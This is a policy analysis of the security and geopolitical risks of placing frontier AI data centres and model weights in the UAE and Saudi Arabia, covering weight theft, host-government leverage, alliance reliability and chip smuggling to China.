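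The other documented cases involve secrets or access rather than weights. Aschenbrenner mentions a Google employee who copied confidential AI code. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about the company's technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then one of the most capable models in existence. The group could use the model, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* does not report that the group copied the weights.

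There appears to be no public case of anyone stealing frontier weights from a site in the Gulf, but this is only weak evidence that such sites are safe. Few frontier weights have been there to steal, and Stargate UAE is not yet known to be in service. Several national security experts also told RAND that the great majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

### What a foreign host adds

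Hackers can attack any site over a network, and foreign agents can bribe staff in California as well as in Abu Dhabi. RAND mostly assumes this kind of attacker, a foreign state that has to work in secret. But it also warns that weights will be "significantly harder" for companies to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home. Because this warning is based on a government's record rather than its constitution, it would also apply to some democracies.

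A host state can plan a theft for years and choose when to act, whereas a foreign agent who gets into a data centre in Texas may have only minutes before someone notices. The host also knows the building. In Abu Dhabi, Khazna, a company in the G42 group, is building the data halls. In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after discovering that the Soviet side had built listening devices into the structure. American workers eventually replaced the top floors, and the embassy did not open until 2000. The Soviet Union was an enemy and the UAE is not, but the case shows how hard it is to secure a building that someone else constructed.

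The host state also has power over the people who work at the cluster. Nearly nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, and their right to stay depends on the government. An engineer from India or Egypt who refused to help the authorities could lose both job and home. An American employer can offer the engineer a lawyer and a flight out, but it can't protect relatives who stay behind.

Local companies supply the electricity and the network connection. Neither by itself gives the host access to the weights, since a developer can encrypt what it sends. But repairs give outsiders reasons to enter a site, and a host that runs the networks can see when and between which places large amounts of data move.

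A host state may be able to demand model weights under its own laws instead of stealing them secretly. Brookings plans to map the powers that different countries have to compel companies to disclose data, and notes that even close allies' laws and intelligence services do not always serve American interests. A legal order would not necessarily yield usable weights if the encryption keys were in the United States, but it could force local staff to open doors or keep quiet. If a manager suspected the host government of theft, the police investigating it would work for that same government.

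Finally, a third country may steal the weights. The Cipher Brief's *Security will be a Critical Aspect of New AI Center*, an opinion article about the Abu Dhabi campus, says that Iranian cyber operations against the UAE date back to 2012 and that some penetrated its oil and gas industries in 2024. It also predicts that Russian intelligence will take an interest in the campus, if only to embarrass the United States. China may have a better chance of stealing the weights than Iran or Russia because of its long ties with Emirati companies. A host could help a foreign intelligence service, choose to ignore it or fail to catch it, and the developer might never learn which had happened.

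A democratic host would also have many of these advantages. Finnish police, for example, could enter a data centre in Finland. But the company could challenge an order in an independent court, and journalists or the opposition might expose a secret operation, so officials who ordered a theft would run a larger personal risk than their counterparts in Abu Dhabi.

### How large is the difference?

If a developer keeps one copy of its weights in its laboratory and another at a second site, the chance that somebody steals at least one of them is

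1 − (1 − chance at the laboratory) × (1 − chance at the second site)

as long as the two chances are independent. Nobody knows the true figures. The table assumes, for illustration, that a second site has a 4 per cent chance of theft each year in Texas and 10 per cent in Abu Dhabi.

| Chance of theft at the laboratory | Total with a second site in Texas | Total with a second site in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
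| 30% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 14.5% |

Moving the second site from Texas to Abu Dhabi raises the total risk of theft by nearly two-thirds if the laboratory is well protected. The increase is only about an eighth if the laboratory is poorly protected, because a thief can easily steal the weights from the laboratory instead.

Weak security in American laboratories is a reason to worry less about the Gulf today, but a poor basis for choosing the site of a campus that will stand for decades. If developers reach SL4 or SL5 security at home by the end of the decade, foreign sites with lower standards will become the obvious targets. If they never do, Aschenbrenner's warning about theft applies almost as much to American sites as to those in the Gulf.

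The calculation leaves out who might steal the weights. An American site is exposed mainly to China and other outside attackers, while an Emirati site is also exposed to the Emirati government. That government already expects to use American models as a customer, so it would steal one mainly to escape the developer's restrictions, keep the model after a quarrel with Washington, or have something to trade.

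### Encryption, sealed hardware and trusted staff

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing tries to close this gap by allowing only a protected area inside the processor to decrypt the weights. Before the owner releases the key, the chip sends a cryptographic proof that it is genuine and running approved software. If this works, the people who run the data center never see the unencrypted weights.

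RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next important step, although it was not ready for regular use in mid-2024. It was still a recommendation two years later. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations what would most improve AI security, and confidential computing came fourth. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell security services, but they name other recommendations, such as audits, as the ones close to their own business.

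Confidential computing is designed for attacks that come through software. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist. They add that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation the UAE and Saudi Arabia have permission to buy, part of the protection depends on a separate processor in the same server. Protected hardware is generally weaker against someone who has physical possession of it and plenty of time. Confidential computing could therefore be a good defence against a dishonest technician or another customer of the same cloud, but developers shouldn't count on it against the host state.

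Tamper protection is meant to guard against physical access. Tamper-evident hardware shows that somebody has opened it, and tamper-responsive hardware can also erase its secret keys when that happens. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth in importance. The SL5 draft would extend such protection to every part of a chip where data is unencrypted, including the parts that do calculations.

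Evidence of tampering helps only if someone loyal to the owner sees it, and erasing keys helps only if the device reacts in time. Neither works if someone altered the device before delivery. These protections are strongest against a host that wants to steal secretly, because Washington might find out and stop sending chips. They do less against a government that no longer cares about that risk. They also come too late for the first clusters, since chip makers need years to design them and owners can't add them to chips already in Abu Dhabi.

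Trusted staff can partly guard against both problems by watching the machines and one another. The SL5 draft sorts employees into five groups by what they can access. Only the most thoroughly vetted may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they must go in pairs. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen, while others called such a limit unnecessary or unrealistic.

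Vetting assumes that a person's record predicts how they will behave under pressure. That is reasonable in a country where an employer can call the police if somebody threatens an employee, but less so where the police may be the ones making the threat. A developer could send Americans with security clearances for the most sensitive jobs, as the United States does at its embassies, but they would still need Emirati visas. A large data centre also needs guards, electricians and cooling engineers, most of whom would be local residents.

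### A terabyte through a narrow pipe

Limiting outgoing data can help protect model weights because the files are so large. IAPS points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and that moving that much data unnoticed is difficult. A device at the edge of the cluster can make it harder still by physically restricting how much data leaves each second.

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored as a single byte. The time needed to send it out of the building is its size divided by the speed of the connection.

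| Outgoing speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second, a common speed for a data-centre link | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second, a fast home or office connection | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second, a strict cap | 93 days |

Under the strict cap, a thief who used the whole connection without interruption would need about three months to copy the weights. The developer would have that long to notice, and the model would be three months old when the last piece arrived. The cap works even if nobody detects the theft, which is why Thiergart and colleagues rely on it as the last barrier when other defences fail. They leave the exact limit to each developer.

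The cap works only if the site's legitimate output is much smaller than the model. If each user receives 50 tokens of text a second, at about four bytes per token, each needs 1,600 bits a second, and a cap of one megabit a second would allow only 625 people to use the model at the same time. A million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits a second, and at that speed a terabyte could leave the site in 83 minutes. Pictures and video would need much more. The cap would then no longer be a barrier, though the developer could still look for suspicious patterns in the traffic.

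RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about this cap. Some called it extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others said it was ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Both views can be right, depending on the site. A cap suits a small government site or a research cluster whose models send back a few pages of results, but not a commercial data centre that serves a continent.

A cap also limits only data sent over the network. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so RAND's SL5 measures include strict rules to stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. Guards have to enforce these rules, and on foreign soil they may answer to the host state.

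### Keeping the best weights at home

A developer can also keep its most capable weights out of the host country, which requires restraint from the developer rather than the host. This defence assumes that the developer can tolerate losing the models it does send.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, which suggests roughly how long a developer would have to wait before sending a model to Abu Dhabi. If it sent each model half a year after release, a thief there would gain little beyond what anyone could soon download. The wait would have to be longer if open models fell further behind, and it might never be long enough for a model with dangerous skills that no open model had matched.

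In the meantime, customers in the Gulf could still use the newest model on servers in Europe. This would add a delay of perhaps one or two tenths of a second, which hardly matters to someone waiting for a written answer. Government agencies and banks that must keep their data in the country would have to use the older model. The developer would lose more, because half-year-old models sell for less, and it would have less reason to pay for a gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi that could run only those models.

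## What could a host government do with the clusters it hosts?

Even if a developer keeps its newest weights out of Abu Dhabi, it still has expensive chips there and customers who rely on them. The Emirati government could exploit that by seizing the cluster, switching it off, asking for favours or making demands under its own laws. The possibility of such actions is often enough to influence the developer, so a host may gain even if it never touches the machines.

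### Seizure

In an open seizure, police or soldiers take over the site and engineers run it on the government's orders. The host immediately gains a lot of computing power. Even if the owner wiped the model weights remotely, the host could install an open-weight model and use it for hacking, military planning or surveillance. The UAE already has surveillance systems that could use the extra capacity. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes Falcon Eye in Abu Dhabi and Oyoon in Dubai, which use thousands of cameras to recognise faces and interpret behaviour.

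By seizing a cluster, the host would lose most of what it hoped to get later. Washington could stop shipments of chips and spare parts, and American companies would withdraw their engineers, software updates and models. The US could also freeze Emirati assets, and it will have more to freeze if the UAE carries out its investment plan, which Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* puts at $1.4 trillion over ten years. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. A government planning a seizure would probably move some of its money first, but it couldn't move physical assets such as a data centre in Texas.

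Withdrawing military protection would be the harshest penalty, but it is a less credible threat than stopping chip shipments because it would hurt the United States much more. American forces use their Gulf bases for their own purposes, and leaving would help Iran.

These penalties take months or years to have their full effect, whereas a host that seizes the machines has them the same day. While AI improves steadily, seizure is a bad choice for any government that still wants good relations with Washington. If progress became runaway, a government might value a few months of computing power more than years of future shipments. The expropriation that Amodei worries about is therefore unlikely in ordinary times and most likely during runaway progress, when it would do the most harm.

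### Switching off the power

A host could also cut a site's electricity or network connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. The same authority would let them give a data centre the lowest priority. They could describe the interruption as maintenance and end it as soon as they got what they wanted.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. Shutting down a one-gigawatt cluster would therefore lose about $2 billion a month. Some of that loss would fall on the Emirati company G42, which is building Stargate UAE and presumably expects income from it. The government would also disrupt its own services, since the Atlantic Council says the campus is meant to supply Emirati agencies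 with a regional version of ChatGPT.

American companies could limit the damage to inference by sending requests elsewhere. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) calls inference "migratory and price sensitive". Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted by EnterpriseAM, says a company like Amazon can move services from a damaged site to another country fairly easily, while a state that runs its own infrastructure may have nowhere to move them. A power cut could therefore hurt local users more than the American operator.

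A large training run is harder to move. A developer also can't store AI capacity in advance, as the United States stores oil in its Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The nearest equivalent is to keep spare chips running elsewhere, which is expensive because the chips lose value before any emergency occurs. The US government could threaten to stop future shipments, but that wouldn't restart the interrupted run.

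### Favours

A host government seems most likely to use a cluster to put quiet pressure on the company operating it, because the government gives up so little by doing so. It can delay engineers' visas, postpone the next grid connection or raise the price of electricity, and let the company know what it wants in return for relenting. That might be money, earlier access to a new model, or less scrutiny of a particular customer.

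The company would often do better to pay a higher electricity price than to move. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of its electricity price would. If the same is true in the UAE, an operator that would lose a year by moving would lose less by staying and paying double.

The company might also argue the host's case in Washington. In October 1973 the heads of the four American companies that owned Aramco, the main oil producer in Saudi Arabia, warned President Nixon that more military aid to Israel would damage relations with Arab producers. A cloud company with a gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi would have a similar reason to oppose new limits on chip exports to the UAE.

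Washington would struggle to respond, since it might never hear of the demand and no single favour would justify a break with an ally. It could at least require companies to report such demands. American law already requires companies to tell BIS when a foreign country asks them to join a boycott of Israel.

### Lawful demands

A host can get some of the same things openly by passing a law. It can order an operator to hand over customers' data, keep certain records in the country, reserve capacity for the government or block certain uses. The host can thus gain information, revenue and a say in how people use AI without breaking any agreement. But it may lose foreign customers who don't want its officials reading their files.

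The United States would struggle to object in principle to a host government demanding data from these clusters, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets it order American companies to produce data they store abroad. An American operator in Abu Dhabi could therefore receive contradictory orders from the two governments.

One possible solution is a "digital embassy", a data centre or part of one that operates under another country's laws. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of its core government databases. According to EnterpriseAM, Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's approval. CSIS reports that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have proposed hosting foreign governments and companies on similar terms.

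Washington could make such an arrangement a condition of chip exports. It would protect an American cluster from many ordinary legal demands, but only as long as the host kept its promise. Estonia can rely on Luxembourg's courts and European Union law to enforce its agreement. In Abu Dhabi, the rulers who granted the exemption could also withdraw it, so the company would depend on Washington to hold them to it.

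### The obsolescing bargain

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in May 2025 that Washington had the leverage to drive a hard bargain, but feared a dependence on the Gulf that could last for decades. The economist Raymond Vernon's 1971 theory of foreign investment, the "obsolescing bargain", explains how both could be true.

*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how a host government can gain bargaining power after a company invests. Before investing, the company can choose among several countries, so the government has to offer good terms. But the company can't move a mine or refinery once it has built one. Local people also learn the business, and high profits may make the original terms look too generous. The government can then raise taxes, demand a share of the business or take all of it.

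Oil in the Gulf followed this pattern. In February 1972 King Faisal of Saudi Arabia bluntly warned the foreign oil companies, and they soon accepted in principle that governments would own 20 per cent of the business, according to EBSCO. The two sides were still negotiating the other terms in June, when Iraq put more pressure on the companies by nationalising the northern fields of the foreign-owned Iraq Petroleum Company. Late that year the companies agreed to joint ownership with Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Abu Dhabi and Qatar, as Resources reported at the time.

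The agreement gave governments a 25 per cent stake, due to rise to 51 per cent by 1982. But by the end of 1974, all four had 60 per cent. Saudi Arabia owned all of Aramco by 1980, while Abu Dhabi let foreign companies keep 40 per cent of its main oil ventures.

Saudi Arabia paid for its shares in Aramco. Arab News' *The 1970s*, an article in a Saudi newspaper, contrasts these "amicable" purchases with the outright seizures in Libya and Iraq. Riyadh never revealed the price, but the article cites informed guesses of $1.5 billion to $2 billion. When Saudi Arabia later created a state company to take over from Aramco, its oil minister promised that technical and marketing arrangements with foreign companies would continue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Will Form State Oil Firm to Reduce U.S. Role*. The Gulf precedent is therefore closer to a series of forced renegotiations than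 to a sudden confiscation. For AI, the equivalent might be G42 asking for a larger stake or for control of the logins.

Evidence from oil nationalisations gives some support to the view that autocracies are riskier hosts. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied nationalisations worldwide from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. In an earlier summary on the economics site VoxEU, they reported that the pattern also held within countries over time, so it doesn't merely reflect lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Libya. By their measures, which include limits on the executive, both Gulf monarchies would count as risky.

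High oil prices made oil companies' assets more tempting to seize, and a worldwide shortage of compute would make clusters more tempting too. The United States would also need the clusters most during such a shortage.

Companies can protect themselves to some extent. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside Chile and abroad. Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, received nothing. American companies' partnerships with G42 may offer similar protection, but G42 could hardly resist the government on their behalf, because its controller is also the UAE's national security adviser.

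### Why chips are not oil wells

Oil keeps its value in the ground, but data-centre operators replace their chips and servers every three to six years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that this equipment accounts for about 80 per cent of capital spending. If the same is true of the $30 billion Stargate UAE, about $24 billion would pay for equipment and $6 billion for buildings, power and cooling. Equipment that loses its value evenly over five years would lose almost $5 billion a year. The longer a host government waits for the investor to reach a point where it cannot easily leave, the less value remains in the equipment the government could use as leverage.

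Each new generation of chips also gives the company a chance to leave if the host has behaved badly, although the existing buildings and grid connection are reasons to stay.

Eden and colleagues report that foreign manufacturers, particularly in high technology, seldom lost bargaining power to the host government after investing, because the host still needed their next product. In the Mexican car industry, the government's bargaining position was strongest before foreign carmakers entered. The companies later gained strength from their ties to local suppliers and the promise of more technology.

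CSIS adds that no country can control compute at a single point the way an oil producer can control oil at the well. AI needs chips, software, energy and data centres, and different countries control them. A Gulf host controls the electricity and the land, so it could disrupt a site but not dominate the industry.

The host still has more leverage over a few weeks than over a few years. It can cut the power in seconds, while a halt in chip shipments hurts only as the old chips age. The United States can also act quickly, because OpenAI could immediately stop Emirati agencies from using its models. But the agencies could switch to open-weight models that are only a few months behind. If China eventually exports competitive chips in large numbers, Washington would lose much of its long-term advantage.

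### A small share of the world's compute

A host's leverage also depends on how much compute it could take away. Epoch AI considers it plausible that AI data centres will have more than 100 gigawatts of capacity worldwide by 2030. The full five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would be under 5 per cent of that total, Stargate UAE under 1 per cent and its first 200 megawatts under 0.2 per cent. These shares would be even smaller if the forecast is too low, which it could be, since all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would already need about 30 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI.

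Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a host with even a single-digit percentage of the global compute supply could do real harm if it can credibly threaten to take that share offline. They compare such a host to a member of OPEC. The Arab oil production cuts of 1973 support this argument. At their worst, they removed less than a tenth of the non-communist world's oil supply, yet the price roughly quadrupled within months.

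But the supply of compute grows much faster than the supply of oil ever did. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, the world would replace a loss of 5 per cent in

log(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ log(3) ≈ 0.05 years, or about 17 days.

If growth slowed to 50 per cent a year, replacement would take about six and a half weeks. Losing the campus would therefore probably be a brief shock to the world economy.

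Losing a site could be much worse for one company. The new chips would already have buyers, so the developer couldn't simply claim them. Epoch AI also finds that the leading laboratories use only a minority of the world's AI compute. If a laboratory has 10 gigawatts in 2030, Stargate UAE alone would be a tenth of its capacity, and the full campus would be half.

Training makes this concentration more serious. Epoch AI expects the largest single training runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, so a five-gigawatt campus could power an entire run at the lower end of that range. A host that stopped that run would delay a leading developer's next model, even if most of the world's AI compute kept working. If the developer led its rivals by six months, a three-month stoppage would halve that lead.

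Developers can reduce this risk by spreading a training run over several sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus. IFP, a Washington think tank, expects the largest clusters of 2030 to need about five gigawatts and probably to span several data centres. If those sites were in different countries, no single host could stop all the work, although losing one site might still slow it badly.

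A site doesn't stay important for long without new investment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record size of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, a cluster that matched the record when it opened would be a quarter the size of the largest one 20 months later. To keep its leverage, the UAE would have to continue expanding, which requires more American chips.

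### Which side depends more?

Supporters of Gulf hosting conclude that the clusters give Washington power over the Gulf rather than the reverse. Lawfare sees the agreements as a way to tie the Gulf states more closely to American technology. War on the Rocks describes data centres, cloud controls and access to compute as tools of American power in the region, but warns that this leverage is fragile and could fail without enforceable rules.

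At present, the Gulf seems to depend more on the United States than the United States does on it. It has little frontier capacity to withhold, and its plans rely on Nvidia's chips and American software. Hosting American infrastructure has also exposed it to attack from Iran, giving it another reason to want American protection. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) notes that the Gulf states had tied their fortunes to American technology just as Iran began bombing it.

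American dependence will grow if companies move important work to the region. CSIS calls the likely result "asymmetric interdependence", in which the United States relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on American technology to diversify its economies. Soliman told EnterpriseAM that "a genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf made a complete reversal of American policy hard to imagine, even if Democrats won the House. He meant this as reassurance, but if Washington can't change its policy because its companies have invested too much, the host has gained the leverage that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy feared.

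It would help to settle who depends more if we knew how long OpenAI could keep to its schedule if the Abu Dhabi cluster went offline, and how long Emirati agencies could work without American models and updates. The first depends on OpenAI's spare capacity elsewhere. TAMM, the government services platform, is a joint project of G42, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to CSIS, so losing American technology could disrupt services such as licence renewals and car registrations.

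The April 2027 decision on G42's licence-free status will offer some evidence. Political economist June Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep that status without restructuring the company. If BIS extended the status even though G42 had changed nothing, that could mean American companies had come to need the campus. But the extension could also be another reward for the UAE's help against Iran, so it would prove little on its own.

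A dispute in which one side had to give up something valuable would be more revealing. AGSI points out that Humain's promise not to build on Chinese technology doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting its American chips. Washington might one day tell Humain to drop any Chinese customers or lose its supply of new hardware. If Humain gave up the income, that would be good evidence that the Gulf depends on the United States more than the reverse. If Washington backed down because American developers couldn't do without the capacity in Riyadh, bargaining power would have begun to shift to the Gulf.

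## How dependable are the Gulf states, and how close to China?

A government that could seize a cluster, or let Chinese companies use it, may not want to do either. Aschenbrenner assumes that autocrats break their promises, while Sacks and Helberg consider the UAE a proven ally. For decades, political scientists have studied the similar question of whether an ally will fight when a treaty requires it.

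### Do democracies keep alliance promises better?

Researchers usually test whether allies are dependable by identifying military alliances whose obligations were triggered by a war, then checking whether each partner did what the treaty text required. Brett Ashley Leeds applied this method to wars between 1816 and 1944 and reported in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that states kept their commitments about 75 per cent of the time. Violations were more common among non-democracies, major powers, and states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed.

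Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch came to the opposite conclusion in a 2004 article, *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*. They argued that voters can lose interest in an alliance and that elections keep bringing in leaders who did not sign it. They also found that democracies came to the aid of allies less often than other states did. Both findings could be right if democracies promise less. Leeds and two colleagues later found that democracies tend to write narrower treaties, which may oblige them only to consult an ally in a crisis, so they can honour the treaty and still stay out of the war.

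*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines how alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001 fared when a new leader relied on different groups in society from the previous one. In non-democracies, such changes were associated with leaving alliances before their scheduled end, but they had no effect in democracies. This suggests that democracies usually keep their alliance treaties even when elections often replace their leaders.

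Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, suspect that much of democracies' apparent advantage in reliability comes from geography. Many democracies are in regions that have long been peaceful, so their alliances are rarely tested. Once Nieman and Gibler accounted for how dangerous each state's surroundings were, democracies were no more reliable than other states, and allies in riskier places broke more commitments. They note that France abandoned Czechoslovakia, a fellow democracy, in 1938.

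Even the rate at which states keep their alliance commitments is uncertain. In *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018), Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the data to 2003 and found that states kept only half their commitments, with 66 per cent kept before 1945 and 22 per cent afterwards. Using newer data and other definitions, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds put the figure at about two-thirds over two centuries in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025). They attribute the low post-war figure for multilateral alliances to a few closely related cases. *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, adds that the method counts only alliances tested by a war between states, so it leaves out alliances that deter every attack.

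These studies can't show how likely Abu Dhabi is to keep an agreement about chips. The United States and the UAE have no mutual defence treaty. Going to war is also a single public decision, whereas hosting a cluster involves thousands of small decisions that outsiders rarely see, such as whom to let into a data hall. A host can therefore break its word unnoticed, unlike an ally that stays out of a war. The research only weakly supports a general preference for democracies. It more strongly supports concern about a change of regime in an autocracy, and about any host in a dangerous region such as the Gulf.

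### The UAE's record with China

Some of the UAE's security ties with China are public. In February 2022 it said it would buy 12 Chinese L-15 training jets, and its air force held joint exercises with China's in Xinjiang in 2023 and 2024. Emirati mobile networks also use Huawei equipment. When Washington negotiated the sale of 50 F-35 fighters to the UAE, one of its main worries was that this equipment might expose the aircraft's secrets. The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021, citing technical requirements, restrictions on how it could use the aircraft, and cost.

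The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that, according to American intelligence, China was secretly building what looked like a military facility at Khalifa port, near Abu Dhabi. The following month, a senior Emirati official confirmed that the UAE had stopped the work because of American concerns, but denied that the facility was military. In 2023 the Washington Post reported, citing leaked American intelligence documents, that construction had apparently resumed.

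The most serious allegations concern G42 and come from unnamed officials. In November 2023 the New York Times reported American intelligence warnings that G42 might be passing advanced American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. The Financial Times later reported that intelligence from 2022 suggested G42 had supplied Huawei with technology that China's military used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. G42 rejects the allegations and denies ties to the Chinese government or military. The agencies have not published their evidence, so outsiders can't tell how strong it was or whether G42 would have known how Huawei used the technology.

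Doubts about the UAE continued after the Biden administration. According to Just Security, in 2025 the State Department still hinted at concerns about sending sensitive technology there, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the country's wider relationship with China.

If the missile report is accurate, it describes conduct before G42 broke with its Chinese partners, so it doesn't show that the break was false. But the same man controlled the company before and after, and the UAE has had the same ruler since 2022, so any change was in their judgement of the country's interests.

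### What the UAE has given up

The removal of Huawei equipment from G42's data centres is the best-documented concession, since Microsoft's staff watched some of it. The sale of G42's Chinese investments is harder to assess. G42 said in early 2024 that it had sold them, reportedly including a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm overseen by Sheikh Tahnoun, had taken over the fund that held them. If so, Tahnoun, who controls G42, still had an interest in them. This matters less than the equipment, because shares in ByteDance don't give China access to chips in Abu Dhabi, but it does show that a promise by G42 doesn't bind the sheikh's other companies.

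The UAE gave up the F-35, at least for now, and kept Huawei in its mobile networks, but it removed Huawei from G42 to obtain Nvidia's chips. One explanation for the difference is that the UAE weighs what each bargain offers against what it requires. Replacing a national phone network is expensive and disruptive, and other countries sell fighter jets, whereas nobody else could supply chips as good as Nvidia's.

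The Abraham Accords are better evidence that the UAE keeps a commitment when that becomes difficult. Hindustan Times notes that in 2020 the UAE signed these agreements, which strengthened ties between Israel and several Arab countries. It maintained relations with Israel through the war in Gaza, which angered people across the Arab world. Its record on financial commitments is more mixed. Just Security says the Commerce Department reportedly approved the November 2025 chip sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges.

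The UAE's part in the war against Iran would count as unusually loyal by the standards of the alliance studies. No treaty required it to fight, it is within range of Iranian missiles, and it coordinated its strikes with the United States and Israel. But Iran had attacked it first, so it could no longer stay out entirely. The war also put little strain on the UAE's relations with China. China is on good terms with Iran, but it buys more Gulf oil than anyone else, so it also benefited when the UAE helped keep tankers moving through the Strait of Hormuz.

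While lobbying for better export status, Emirati officials pointed to India, which Washington named a Major Defense Partner in 2016 and moved to export group A:5, with better trade terms, in 2018. The precedent may not reassure everyone, because India has kept buying Russian weapons and, since 2022, has also bought large amounts of Russian oil. India has been a useful partner to the United States throughout, but better access to American technology did not make it choose between Washington and Moscow.

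### Saudi Arabia is a separate case

Saudi Arabia has done less than the UAE to separate itself from Chinese technology, and Washington has given it less; the kingdom was not part of the July 2026 upgrade. Its military ties with China are also older. It secretly bought Chinese ballistic missiles in the 1980s, a purchase that became public in 1988. CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported in December 2021 that, according to American intelligence, Saudi Arabia was making its own missiles with Chinese help. Satellite images of a suspected production site supported the claim.

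A venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, invested in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024. The Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu in January 2025, saying it had helped to modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputes. Huawei has run a cloud region from Riyadh since 2023. There is no known Saudi equivalent of G42's removal of Chinese equipment.

Saudi officials have at least said they would choose the United States over China. In 2024 the head of Alat, a state-owned technology manufacturer, said the company would pull out of China if the United States asked. Humain has promised not to build on Chinese technology, which is easier for it than for G42 because Humain is new and has little to remove. In November 2025 the United States named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally and signed a defence agreement with it, but neither step commits the United States by treaty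 to defend Saudi Arabia.

Saudi Arabia also keeps its diplomatic options open. It restored relations with Iran in 2023 in a deal that China brokered. Just Security describes a similar approach in Saudi and Emirati AI investments, some of which go to neither superpower. MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris linked to the French developer Mistral, and Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum-computing company.

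All this means that Washington would be relying on promises that Saudi Arabia has hardly begun to carry out, not that the kingdom is hostile to the United States. Because Saudi Arabia still needs licences for advanced chips, the United States can demand action before each large shipment, as it once did with G42.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

A Chinese company can use chips it is not allowed to buy by having them smuggled into China (diversion) or by renting chips located abroad (remote access). Diversion is illegal, but remote access appeared to be legal until November 2026.

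National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as American controls on China tightened. Demand fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to rent computing power to Chinese customers. Some chips were probably smuggled onward too, but companies had little reason to smuggle chips they could apparently rent lawfully.

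Court cases and press reports show both practices in many kinds of country.

| Place | What happened | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A Houston company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips | Diversion | Guilty pleas, 2025 |
| Singapore | Three men allegedly lied about who would use servers worth $390 million, which went on to Malaysia | Suspected diversion | Charges, 2025 |
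| Malaysia | Chinese engineers flew in with suitcases of hard drives and trained AI models on rented servers | Use abroad | Wall Street Journal report |
| Indonesia | A Shanghai company used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a local operator's data centre | Remote access | Wall Street Journal report; apparently lawful at the time |
| Japan | Tencent used a large part of an operator's 15,000 Blackwell chips through an intermediary | Remote access | Financial Times report; apparently lawful at the time |
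| UAE | Smugglers allegedly sent AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE | Diversion | One unnamed source, Reuters, 2025 |

The largest arrangement in the table was in Japan, a democracy and one of America's closest allies. Chinese customers went where chips were available and the law seemed to allow it, whether or not the country was a democracy. So the case for excluding the Gulf can't rest on the idea that chips in democracies are out of China's reach.

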